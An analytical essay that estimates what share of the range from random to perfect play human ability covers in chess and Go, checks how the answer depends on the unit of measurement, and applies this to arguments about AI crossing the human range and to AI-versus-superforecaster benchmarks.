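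Confidence affects how well people play even when they are trying their hardest. A contributor to the 2019 Go thread suggested that the right handicap is close to whatever the weaker player believes it is, because a player who expects to lose plays worse. Something similar may have happened in Shin's first game. KataGo's first move was so unusual that Shin thought the program was playing to exploit him. He became too defensive, then overcompensated and started a fight he lost.

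People can also learn to beat a particular program. Xiong had a losing record on his first day in the challenge, and later said that playing many fast games against Leela without its queen had helped. Shin had prepared specifically for KataGo by studying with it, while KataGo had no preparation for him. In the second game, he chose a long, complicated opening sequence he had memorised, which filled a corner of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up.

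Programs can also gain from training for handicap games. KataGo's handicap mode comes from games in which one copy could search more than the other, so the stronger copy learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent would struggle to answer. A contributor to the 2019 thread expected a program trained this way to give larger handicaps than a perfect player could, and guessed that professionals might be "4 stones from God and 6 stones from the Devil". Another contributor doubted that trickery was worth two extra stones against professionals, but the special versions of Leela show that the effect can be large in chess.

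A handicap is a fair measure of the distance to perfect play only if the program plays normally. Shin's sponsors hope to repeat the match every year, and next year they may keep the two stones but switch on KataGo's handicap mode and let it calculate during Shin's turns. If Shin then loses, those two settings will be the most likely reasons, and KataGo may be no stronger than before in an even game.

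## Calculating the human share in chess

The human share depends on four ratings. A first calculation can set them at 0 for random play, 800 for a beginner, 2882 for the strongest human (Carlsen's record) and 3800 for perfect play.

The figure of 3,800 comes from engine lists, whose zero point may differ from FIDE's, but counting up from Carlsen's rating of 2,882 gives nearly the same number. Stockfish is about 800 points above him, and half of the 191 points that Regan allows for perfect play adds another 95, for a total of 3,777.

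human band = 2,882 − 800 = 2,082

full range = 3,800 − 0 = 3,800

human share = 2,082 / 3,800 = 55%

headroom = 3,800 − 2,882 = 918, or 24% of the full range

The other 21% lies between random play and the beginner.

### How the inputs change the result

The table changes one rating at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Human share | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 24% |
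| Perfect play at 3,330 | 63% | 13% |
| Perfect play at 4,170 | 50% | 31% |
| Perfect play at 5,240 | 40% | 45% |
| Perfect play at 6,870 | 30% | 58% |
| Random play at −500 | 48% | 21% |
| Random play at 477 | 63% | 28% |
| Beginner at 600 | 60% | 24% |
| Beginner at 1,280 | 42% | 24% |

The ceiling of 3,330 assumes that Stockfish is only 450 points above Carlsen and already plays perfectly. The ceiling of 4,170 assumes that Stockfish is 1,100 points above him and that perfect play is another 191 points above Stockfish. The two highest ceilings come from the straight-line extrapolations, which are unlikely to be right. The rating of 477 for random play comes from Elo World and is not on FIDE's scale.

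FIDE has never published a rating as low as 800, so a beginner's rating of 800 must come from some other scale. If it means 200 points below a player rated 1,000 on FIDE's old list, FIDE's 2024 correction raises it to 1,280. The rating for random play should stay the same, because estimates of it come mostly from matches between engines, which the distortion in FIDE's list did not affect.

The beginner's rating affects the share most per rating point. Raising it by 100 lowers the share by 2.6 percentage points, while raising the ceiling or lowering the floor by 100 lowers it by only 1.4. The beginner's rating is also very uncertain. Raising it from 600 to 1,280 lowers the share by 18 percentage points, compared with a change of 13 across the plausible range of ceilings and 6 or 7 for floors between 0 and −500. The ceiling would matter most only if 5,240 or 6,870 were a serious possibility.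 The champion's rating hardly matters. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* lists Carlsen at 2841 in June 2026, and using that instead of the record lowers the share by one percentage point.

The central estimate of the human share is 55%, or 49–60% after allowing for uneven stretching of the scale. If every plausible error shifted the estimate in the same direction, the share could be as low as 34% or as high as 68%. A range of 40–60% seems fair, with the lower half a little more likely, because random play probably rates below 0 and the FIDE correction can only raise the beginner's rating.

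### Where active players fall

The human range has one person at the top and many thousands near the bottom. FIDE's numbers put the strongest 5% of rated players at roughly 2200 and above. *FIDE Set To Make Significant Changes To Rating System In January* gives 346,000 players below 2000 in 2023, about 85% of the list, which implies a total of around 407,000. Sonas counted 20,088 players at 2200 or above in January 2024, which is 4.9% of that total.

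Titles give a rough estimate of the rating at which the top 1% begins. ChessStats counts 297,286 active players, of whom 1,309 are grandmasters and 2,451 are international masters, together 1.3% of the total. An international master must have reached a rating of 2400 at some point, so the top 1% probably begins near 2400, though some title holders have since dropped below it.

The median is harder to estimate. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* shows players increasingly clustering around 1500, with a concentration at the rating floor of 1400. A reasonable guess for the world median is in the 1600s. ChessTV's *United States Chess Federation* counts American players with FIDE ratings in each band, which allows a check on one country. The American figures below assume that players are evenly spread within each band.

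| Position among active players | World, approximate | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1,400 | 1,510 |
| Median | 1,600s | 1,760 |
| 95th percentile | 2,200 | 2,230 |
| 99th percentile | 2,400 | 2,470 |

The middle 90% of the world's active players therefore span about 800 rating points, or 21% of the full range. In the United States, the middle 90% span 720 points, or 19%. Both spans are well under half of the band from beginner to champion. The top 1% worldwide, about 3,000 people, span the 480 points from 2400 to Carlsen's rating, nearly a quarter of the band.

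The rating floor probably makes the world figure too narrow at the bottom. The distribution is also changing. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* found that the gaps between percentiles narrowed between March 2024 and June 2025. In the separate US Chess pool, the gap between the lower and upper ends may be widening (Glickman 2026, *Ratings Committee Report*).

These percentiles describe tournament players, and the answer depends on which players are counted. In US Chess' *2002 Regular Rating Distribution Chart* (2002), the top 1% of all members began at about 2280. Without the scholastic members, who were nearly all much weaker, the top 1% began at about 2360.

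The effect is far larger at the lower end of the human range. A user called Andrew compared active US Chess members in 2013 and found a median rating of 1390 among those with at least 25 games and 410 among those with fewer. Either median could represent an ordinary weak player. If US ratings were equal to FIDE ratings, the human share would be 39% counting from 1390 and 65% from 410.

Online pools are weaker still. A comment in the forum thread *Chess.com Rating Distribution* gives an average rating of 664 among almost 51 million rapid players on the site. According to another thread, *TIL 5 years ago a 1000 rapid rating was 49th percentile*, a rating of 1000 was almost exactly the median in 2019 but was higher than those of 81% of players in 2024. The poster suspected that the pandemic had brought in many casual players and that ratings had not deflated much. If so, a human band that starts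 at the median online player widened because casual players joined, even though no one played differently.

### The adult who does not play

Chess.com had over 225 million registered accounts in September 2025, according to its page *Chess Stats* (2025). Even if each belonged to a different person, that would be under 3% of the world's population. FIDE's list has about 560,000 names, according to Howard, which is under 0.01% of the population. The median adult is therefore not a chess player, so the median of any rating list can't be used in place of the median adult.

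An adult who doesn't know the rules can't finish a legal game, so no rating applies. Someone who has just learned them and played a few games might rate about 200, which would make the human share 71%. One participant in an online discussion guessed that the same person might reach 800 after a month of casual play, which would bring the share back to 55%. Both ratings are guesses, but they show that the median adult's place on the scale depends mainly on how much practice the person gets before the test, and nothing in chess determines that amount.

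### Twice as far or hundreds of times as far

The same online discussion began with a much more extreme claim, that the gap between Carlsen and the median human was 10 to 1,000 times the gap between the median human and a dumb one. A critic replied that, on the rating scale, the first gap was only about twice the second.

They mostly agreed about the ratings. Put the weakest player at 0, the median player at 1,000 and Carlsen at 2,850. The gaps are 1,000 and 1,850 points, so the upper one is 1.85 times the lower. The author instead converted each gap into odds:

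median against weakest: 10^(1,000/400) = 316 to 1

Carlsen against median: 10^(1,850/400) = 42,170 to 1

The second number is 133 times the first, well inside the claimed range. The arithmetic is correct, and no chess game could show which version is right, because both predict the same results.

Felten made this point for Princeton CITP with a system he called ExpElo, which replaces each rating with its exponential and predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference. Its predictions are the same as Elo's, but steady progress in Elo becomes exponential progress in ExpElo. Felten preferred Elo as the natural measure, partly because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 Elo points wide. This is weak support, since the federation could have chosen its classes differently. A reader objected that only the order of players is real and any number attached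 to it is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess.

The critic in the online dispute had a better argument. A player who is as much better than the median player as the median player is than the weakest would be rated 2,000, and one better by the same amount again would be rated 3,000, above Carlsen. Carlsen's lead over the median player is therefore less than twice the median player's lead over the weakest, although the author called it 133 times as large. The same reasoning applies to training. If a player gains 50 points from puzzles and then 50 from studying openings, it is natural to say that the two together brought twice the improvement of either. But each gain multiplies the player's odds by 1.33, and the two together multiply them by 1.78.

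Odds are a sensible way to express how many games the weaker player would lose for each one won, but they are unsuitable for a drawing that shows gaps side by side.

Another claim from the same source is that chess champions are closer to the best possible play than to the median player. Measuring skill in odds, a unit chosen to make the human range look wide, contradicts this. Against the random player, the odds are 100 to 1 for a beginner, 16 million to 1 for Carlsen and 3.2 billion to 1 for perfect play. If those numbers were positions on a line, people would cover 0.5% of it and 99.5% would lie above Carlsen.

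Plain expected score distorts the line in the opposite direction. Against a random player, another random player scores 50%, a beginner 99% and Carlsen almost 100%. Nearly all of the improvement then comes below the beginner's level, and the human band covers 2% of the line.

### Error per move

Ratings also don't measure how well anyone played. In CNRS News' *How should chess players be rated?*, the researcher Alliot points out that a player can win while playing badly if the opponent plays worse. Counting errors per move instead measures how far a player's moves are from the best ones.

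In the endings where half the legal moves were blunders, online amateurs made 87% fewer errors than random play would. Tournament players avoided another 11% of the random-play errors, leaving only 2%. They therefore had very little room to improve, but endings are a poor guide to whole games, and the amateurs were not beginners.

Agreement with an engine measures play over whole games. Regan argues in his University at Buffalo notes that it should rise linearly with rating. Wherever it does, counting matching moves gives the same relative distances between human players as counting rating points. The two measures differ at the ends of the scale, where nobody has data.

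*Should These Quantities Be Linear?* also extends two of these lines downwards. The line for agreement with the engine's top move reaches 100% at a rating of about 5,400 and 0% at about −1,000. The line for agreement with any of its top three moves reaches 100% at 4,000 and 0% at −3,250. Zero agreement is worse than random play, since a random player with 35 legal moves picks the engine's top move about 3% of the time and one of its top three about 9% of the time. Those percentages correspond to ratings of about −800 on the first line and −2,600 on the second.

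A rating of −2,600 for random play is far below the range from −500 to 0. Regan fitted both lines to players above 2000 and extended them across thousands of points, so they are poor evidence about random play. They do show how much the choice of error measure matters:

| Unit | Random play to beginner | Beginner to Carlsen | Carlsen to perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating points (log-odds) | 21% | 55% | 24% |
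| Odds against the random player | nearly 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Expected score against the random player | 98% | 2% | nearly 0% |
| Choosing the engine's first move | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| Choosing one of its top three | 52% | 31% | 17% |

The last two rows assume that a perfect player would match the engine every time. If a perfect player matched the engine's first choice only 78% of the time, about as often as strong engines match one another, the human share in the fourth row would rise from 33% to 43%.

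### Computing power per rating point

Counting doublings of computing power instead might show how hard the human band is for machines to cross. Felten observed that over several decades, exponential improvements in computer speed and algorithms had produced roughly linear gains in Elo. This suggests that each additional rating point required about the same proportional improvement, at least for a while.

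In the early 2000s, each doubling of an engine's speed added 50 points to its rating. At that rate, the 2,082 points from beginner to Carlsen would take 42 doublings, and the 800 points below the beginner would take another 16. In 2014, each doubling added 30 points, and at that rate the 918 points above Carlsen would take 31 doublings. The human share would then be 42 of 89 doublings, or 47%.

This is a rough illustration, because nobody seems to have measured the gain per doubling of computing power over the full range. The estimate for the headroom is also almost certainly too low, since the gain per doubling keeps shrinking and the last few points might take more doublings than all the rest. Doubling the computing power used in training gives a different gain, about 150 points in Jones's experiments with Hex.

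The dispute over odds also applies to computing power. If we count total operations instead of doublings, each doubling adds as many operations as the previous total, so practically the whole range lies above Carlsen. Both counts measure how much more computation a particular kind of program needs to move along the scale, not differences among people, who don't become champions by doubling their brain speed.

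### Conclusions that survive a change of unit

Any unit that gives better players higher numbers places random play below a beginner, a beginner below Carlsen, and Carlsen below Stockfish. Every such unit therefore shows some headroom and a superhuman margin.

Comparing a range with part of itself is also safe. For example, the middle 90% of active players cover a smaller range than the one from beginner to champion, and a higher rating for perfect play always means a lower human share.

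Comparisons between two separate parts of the range depend on the unit. The human share is 40–60% in rating points, and the human band is wider than the headroom. In odds, the headroom is far wider than the human band. Even in rating points, the claim that Carlsen is closer to perfect play than to the median tournament player depends on the rating assumed for perfect play. If perfect play is 3,800, he is 918 points below it and about 1,230 above a median player rated 1,650. If it is 4,170, he is slightly closer to the median player.

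## Whether the result carries over from games to general ability

In rating points, people cover roughly half of the range from random to perfect play in chess, and probably in Go too. Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side, is about general intelligence, so the chess result counts against it only if games are a fair sample of what minds do.

### The argument from similar brains

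The argument behind the drawing has four steps:

1. Human brains are nearly alike. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and *My Childhood Role Model* allows Einstein at most some "minor genetic differences".
2. Among all possible brain designs, the least and most able humans are therefore very close together, much closer than either is to a chimpanzee.
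3. Engineers need little extra effort to get from one design to another that is close by.
4. Machines that reach the level of the least able humans will therefore soon pass the most able.

Yudkowsky argues for the first two steps in his essay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument further in *Superintelligence* (2014). Davis (2014) reports in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* that Bostrom concludes machines will take far longer to get from a mouse's level to an ordinary person's than from an ordinary person's to Einstein's. According to *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, this matters because people will have ample time to see powerful AI coming if it improves slowly from village idiot to Einstein, but AI will pass human level almost at once if those two levels are close together.

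How far the scale extends above Einstein is a separate question. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reports Bostrom's view that Einstein is probably closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence, a system that vastly exceeds humans in virtually all areas. Yudkowsky places planet-sized brains from science fiction above Einstein on the scale, but admits that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. His better evidence is that the brain is poorly suited to some tasks. For example, multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, with trillions of synapses firing.

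The third step is the weakest. Davis agrees that the difference between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between man and mouse, but denies that crossing it must therefore be fast. Scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thought processes everyone shares, partly because people like him are rare.

### Differences in performance

AI Impacts replies with evidence of how widely human performance varies. In a 1957 study of research laboratories, the most productive scientists often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

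The comparisons of scientists and students leave out most people, since few work in a laboratory or enter the Putnam. Including everyone would widen the range. But output also depends on opportunity and effort, and AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the variation comes from general ability.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts also looked at how many years machines took to get from weak human play to the best.

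| Skill | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, a program rated about 800 | 2006, a program rated above any human | 49 years |
| Go | By 1987, programs better than a beginner | 2017, AlphaGo | over 30 years |
| Checkers | 1952, a program that could challenge a respectable amateur | 1994, Chinook | about 40 years |
| Jeopardy!, a quiz show | Level of the weaker champions | 2011, IBM's Watson | 2–3 years |

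The Jeopardy! figure covers only the top of the human range. AI Impacts guesses that the whole range is at least four times as wide, which would mean AI took about a decade to cross it.

The starting dates are uncertain. For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) relies on a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that gives no source for its ratings. Another unsourced chart rates a machine above 1000 in about 1950. The end date is the year Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, which is higher than Carlsen's later record. If the end date were instead 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the crossing would have taken 40 years.

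*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs. The end date also relies on inference. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, but three games do not prove that it was stronger. By October, a new version could win 89 of 100 games against the May version, a gap of 363 rating points. Grace reasons that the new version was therefore stronger than Ke unless he would have beaten the May version at least 89% of the time. This assumes that rating gaps add up, which they do not always do among Go programs, but the margin here is large.

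The chess figures suggest that machines took decades to cross the human band because it is wide. They improved about as fast above the band as within it. They gained about 2,100 points between 1957 and 2006, or 43 a year, and on the Swedish list they gained another 656 points by July 2020, or 47 a year.

The distance from random play to beginner level looks different in years than in rating points. A beginner is probably 600 to 1,300 points above random play. But the first complete chess program, written around 1957, seems to be the one Moravec rated at 800, so by AI Impacts' definition machines took no time to reach beginner level. That definition excludes the decades of work needed to build a computer that could run the program.

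Programs crossed the human range much faster in some later cases. The same research group estimates that it took about three years in image classification, where a program names what a photograph shows. Hardly anyone spends years practising this, so the best human is probably not far ahead of a careful beginner.

Competition mathematics is harder to explain this way, because the best contestants train for years. Language models went from weak contestants to nearly the best in 28 months. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, an American school contest, which is the average score from guessing every answer. It did better on the more advanced AMC 12, scoring 60. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

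AI may have crossed the human range quickly because progress was fast rather than because the range was narrow. Far more money and computing power went into language models in those 28 months than into chess programs in the 1960s. The time taken to cross the range therefore cannot show which drawing is right, although it matters most to anyone who wants warning of what comes next.

### Broken machines and better designs

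AI Impacts' other reply disputes the third step, which infers from similar designs that little effort is needed to get from one to the other. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike but have very different top speeds. The slow ones have a broken part, such as a fuel tank, and can be repaired in an afternoon, whereas designing a rocket car took centuries. Someone building a car from scratch would therefore be wrong to conclude from the yard that a car that reaches two miles an hour is close to rocket speed.

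People may likewise differ in ability because some brains are better-built copies of the same design. Grace's extreme example is a dead brain, which closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of a dead person long ago, but that did not mean it would soon pass living people.

Harmful mutations are one reason to expect such differences. They arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each child is born with one new harmful mutation on average, and that each mutation a person carries lowers their expected number of children by 1%. Mutations then build up until people carry about 100 each, because at that point selection removes one per person each generation, as many as arise. By chance, people typically carry about 10 more or fewer than the average. If each mutation slightly lowers ability, people will differ in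 ability. This would be true whether a better brain were easy or hard to design.

Grace makes an exception for the case where the harm from a typical mutation is closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. The spread among people would then contain information about that difficulty.

Uneven talents are a problem for one version of this explanation. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that general faults, such as inefficient or poorly connected neurons, should make a person worse at nearly everything. Yet some people are brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. Mental abilities do correlate strongly across people, so general faults may still explain part of the variation. Other mutations could damage particular abilities, which would fit both Grace's argument and uneven talents.

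A reader of Grace's article suggested that computers might improve quickly by becoming better copies of one design. Grace replied that this would be strange, since the best existing AI is by definition the best that people have designed, and nobody would leave a good design with only broken copies. Neural networks have made the suggestion more plausible, because a network trained with little computing power is in effect a weak copy of a good design. Its developers can often improve it greatly by training it more, as Jones did in Hex.

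The broken-machine argument shows that the similarity of human brains doesn't imply AI will cross the human range quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. AI Impacts accepts this and concludes that people would vary widely in ability whatever the nature of intelligence, so the variation alone is little evidence of how fast AI will progress.

### How much of the difference is practice

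People with similar brains can also differ because they have practised different things. A contributor to an online discussion of Yudkowsky's drawing pointed out that a thousand years ago the median person could not write or do arithmetic. Schooling changed this without changing the brain. In chess, the human share may fall from 71% to 55% if the bottom of the human band is an adult who has played for a month instead of one who has just learned the rules.

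If practice explains most of the range, people may learn at similar speeds but perform very differently. The same contributor tried to check this with a 1960s experiment in which people and animals learned to pick the odd object out of a group.

| Learners | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 760 |
| Fastest human group | 138 |

The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys, and the fastest people needed 622 fewer than the children, so the two gaps look about equal. But the children were only 1.9 times as fast as the monkeys, while the fastest people were 5.5 times as fast as the children, so the comparison again depends on the units. Some of the gap between the human groups is also due to age, because the slowest group consisted of small children. The experiment doesn't show that people learn at nearly the same speed.

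Once a program can learn a skill through practice, it may cross the human range very quickly, however wide the range is. Jones's best Hex networks went from random to perfect play on small boards within a single training run. The decades that AI Impacts counts for chess and Go include the time people needed to invent programs that could learn this way. AI Impacts says that general intelligence may behave differently from games, for example because training matters less.

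### Wechsler's ratios

The psychologist David Wechsler tried to measure the width of the human range directly in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to Stephenson's review, he collected about 90 sets of measurements, from body temperature to memory span. He treated each group as 1,000 people ranked in order and divided the 999th person's result by the 2nd's, which excluded the highest and lowest. Most of the ratios were small. They ranged from 1.04 for body temperature and 1.86 for pulse rate to 3.81 for a difficult learning test, and many of the mental and athletic ones fell between two and three.

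This seems to support Yudkowsky, but a ratio of 2 gives a wider band than the one he drew. If one person jumps twice as high as another, the gap between them is half the height of the better jump. In general, if the ratio is r, the human range covers 1 − 1/r of the distance from zero to the best human.

| Measurement | Ratio | Human range as part of the distance from zero to the top |
|---|---|---|
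| High jump | 2.02 | 50% |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 | 57% |
| Card sorting | 2.50 | 60% |
| Difficult learning test | 3.81 | 74% |

Chess gives a figure similar to Wechsler's if random play is rated zero. Carlsen's rating of 2882 is 3.6 times a beginner's 800, so the range from beginner to Carlsen covers 72% of the distance from random play to Carlsen. If random play is rated −500, the ratio falls to 2.6 and the share to 62%. The similarity may be a coincidence, since Wechsler compared the extremes of 1,000 people, while the chess figures compare a beginner with the best of many millions.

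The ratios also depend on where the scale's zero is. Body temperature varies by a factor of 1.04 in degrees Celsius but only about 1.005 in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. An IQ of zero doesn't mean no intelligence, so ratios between IQs mean little. Stephenson objected that mental tests could give almost any ratio. In an entrance test at University College London, the equivalent scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8, and Stephenson thought a more varied group could raise the ratio into the hundreds.

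Wechsler's small ratios can be consistent with the tenfold differences among scientists. A contributor to the online discussion suggested that output may come from multiplying together several factors, such as intelligence, ideas and hard work. If three factors each vary 2.2-fold, someone at the top on all three produces about ten times as much as someone at the bottom. Very few people are at the same extreme on all three, so the differences this produces would usually be smaller.

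Wechsler's book can't show how far people are from their limits. Turkheimer points out in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what a person can do now, like the number of suitcases in a car's trunk rather than the number that would fit. The ratios therefore mix talent with practice, as chess ratings do.

### Whether general ability has a scale

Both drawings put every mind on one line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that no such line exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. One plausible weighting might score a system at 3.56, while an equally plausible one might give it a very different score.

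People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but machines need not follow the same pattern. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this proves broad human-level ability. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy. KataGo fits this description even within Go, since it plays far better than any professional but loses to a trick that amateurs can copy.

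If they are right, general ability has no human band to measure, and the fourth step of the argument from similar brains has no clear meaning. Suppose general ability consisted of ten skills, and machines crossed the human range in one skill at a time, taking three years for each. Crossing all ten would take 30 years. For most of that time, machines would be superhuman at some skills and very bad at others, and they would never resemble either a village idiot or Einstein.

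In a related objection from 2014, Davis argues that the expected speed of the step from human to superhuman intelligence depends heavily on treating intelligence as one-dimensional, even though Bostrom could defend that treatment as a simplification. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, describes intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good modules, with "no one place to improve it".

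The best reply is that some comparisons need no weights. If a machine beats the best humans at every task that matters, it comes out ahead however those tasks are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to this, since it requires a system to exceed people in virtually all domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is less likely than one with gaps in its abilities, but their prediction doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

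A single rating predicts most chess games well, even though players have different strengths and some results form cycles. One number could also work for general ability if skills correlate strongly enough, which researchers could test by hiding some of a system's results and predicting them from the rest. Some correlation seems likely, because many real tasks share steps such as planning or finding information. But even if one number predicted results well, the scale would still lack a bottom and a top, and without those nobody can calculate how much of the range human ability covers.

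### What makes games unusual

The measurement requires fixed rules and clear results. The rules of chess define a random player and a perfect one, and every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss. Writing a novel or running a hospital has no agreed list of legal moves, and no result that shows who did it perfectly.

Fixed rules don't guarantee that human ability covers a wide range, though. Arithmetic also has fixed rules, but on a speed scale that includes a cheap computer, even the best human calculators are barely above beginners. People do much better at chess, partly because good moves depend on recognising patterns, which brains do well. Using arithmetic as the sample would give a picture much more like Yudkowsky's.

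Human ability probably covers more of the range in chess and Go than in most skills because people have studied these games for so long. Generations of players have worked out openings and endings, and champions start as children and compete full-time. This raises the level of the best players but not of beginners. Human ability should cover less of the range in skills that few people practise seriously, as seems to be the case for image classification.

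The form of a contest also widens the range of human ability, because small differences per move add up over a game. In chess, the clock makes faster thinkers stronger players. Davis notes that a machine ten times as fast as another can do nothing that the slower one couldn't do in ten times as long. That is true of proving a theorem, but a chess player who needs ten times as long loses on time.

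Games therefore show that people with similar brains can perform very differently on a difficult task, so similar brains don't imply similar performance. But chess and Go are a poor sample for estimating how much of the range of general ability humans cover, because they have a clear upper limit on performance and humans have practiced them for an unusually long time.

The headroom above human ability is the part of the result least certain to carry over. In chess it is limited because a good enough player can hold a draw against anyone. Most other tasks have no such limit, but they may have a different one. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also quoted by Brundage, suggested in 2015 that machines might hit a wall because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. Chess engines' shrinking gains from deeper search are only weak evidence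 of such a wall, because frequent draws explain at least part of the decline.

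## Forecasting how far machines will exceed people

If Regan is right that no player could be more than 191 rating points above the best chess engine, that engine's lead over Carlsen can grow from about 800 points to about 1,000 at most. Few tasks outside games have such a well-measured ceiling, so a forecast for another task has to start by looking for one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the task, including the time allowed, the people who set the human standard and the tools they may use.
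2. Ask whether the task has a ceiling and what causes it.
3. Estimate the headroom between the best people and that ceiling.
4. Choose a unit that matters in practice.
5. Forecast the superhuman margin from the machines' rate of progress, without letting it exceed the headroom.

The choice of whom to compare machines with can determine the forecast by itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is not more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who use AI. Someone who may consult a machine can always copy its answer, so the machine's margin over that person is about zero, even in chess. This comparison may be the right one for asking who will stay in control, but it hides how much the machine contributes. The margins below therefore compare machines with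 people working without AI.

For the third step, any lead that a machine already has over the best people is a minimum for the headroom.

### How a tiny gap in score can decide nearly every game

Carlsen and a perfect player would both score almost 100% against a random player, so by that measure Carlsen has almost no room to improve. Yet on the central estimate for chess, the perfect player would score 99.5% against Carlsen.

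Which figure matters depends on what people use the skill for. A chess player or a stock trader profits from being better than the opponent, so a small lead can bring in nearly all the winnings. A farmer who relies on a weather forecast cares only about how often it is wrong. A forecaster who is right on three or four more days a year than the farmer's current one may win the forecasting contest every year without noticeably helping the farmer.

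### Tasks that nobody can do well

Headroom is small when people already do a task almost perfectly, as in noughts and crosses. It is also small when the task is so hard that even unlimited intelligence would not help much. Chaos theory shows that some predictions are this hard.

In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. The time for which a forecast remains useful is roughly

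doubling time of the error × log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error)

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that errors in a weather forecast double every two days and that the forecast becomes useless once they have grown 32-fold. The forecast then works for 10 days, because 32-fold growth takes five doublings. Measurements ten times as precise would add only about 6.6 days, and ones a thousand times as precise would add about 20. After about ten days, real weather simulations predict less accurately than the historical average for the place. Better instruments could extend this limit somewhat, but quantum physics limits the precision of any measurement, and chaos can magnify even atomic uncertainties until they affect large events.

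Some things about a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but the average rainfall for the month it falls in is easy to estimate. But the averages themselves can change unpredictably, and then estimating them fails too.

Even when the ceiling on prediction is low, the ceiling on getting results can still be high. A good pinball player cannot calculate the ball's path many bounces ahead, but can keep it in parts of the table where it is easier to control. People deal with unpredictable weather by building roofs. A system that responds strongly to small disturbances may even be easy to steer if someone can keep measuring it and correcting its course. Steering gets harder when they can do this only intermittently or when other people are pushing the system in other directions.

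Chaos may also limit how well anyone can predict or manipulate a person. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but it is unclear how much this affects the behaviour of a whole brain.

### The 2025 prediction about forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They attributed the machines' lead in chess mainly to speed, which matters little in most work. But speed is only part of the explanation, because the estimated 800-point gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is for slow games, in which people have hours to think.

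They made a definite prediction about two tasks. AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by chance, and that people are already close to the limit this sets.

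The usual way of scoring forecasts makes this idea exact. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the best obtainable probability is p and a forecaster says f, the average score is

p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score is the sum of the irreducible error, p(1 − p), and the forecaster's own error, (f − p)², where p is the event's true probability and f is the forecast. When an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 40% scores 0.22. Lower scores are better, so even a perfect forecaster scores poorly on such questions. The headroom for machines is the average of (f − p)² for the best people, which is hard to measure because nobody knows p.

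### Machines against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and generates others automatically from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017. Models had improved by 0.015 in the year to October 2025, and the update's linear projection had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

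Machines matched superforecasters a few months before the forecast's central date. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the automatically generated questions.

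Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline is from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The humans and the newest machines answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the questions' difficulty. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In a February 2026 survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters' median prediction was that AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark score by 2028.

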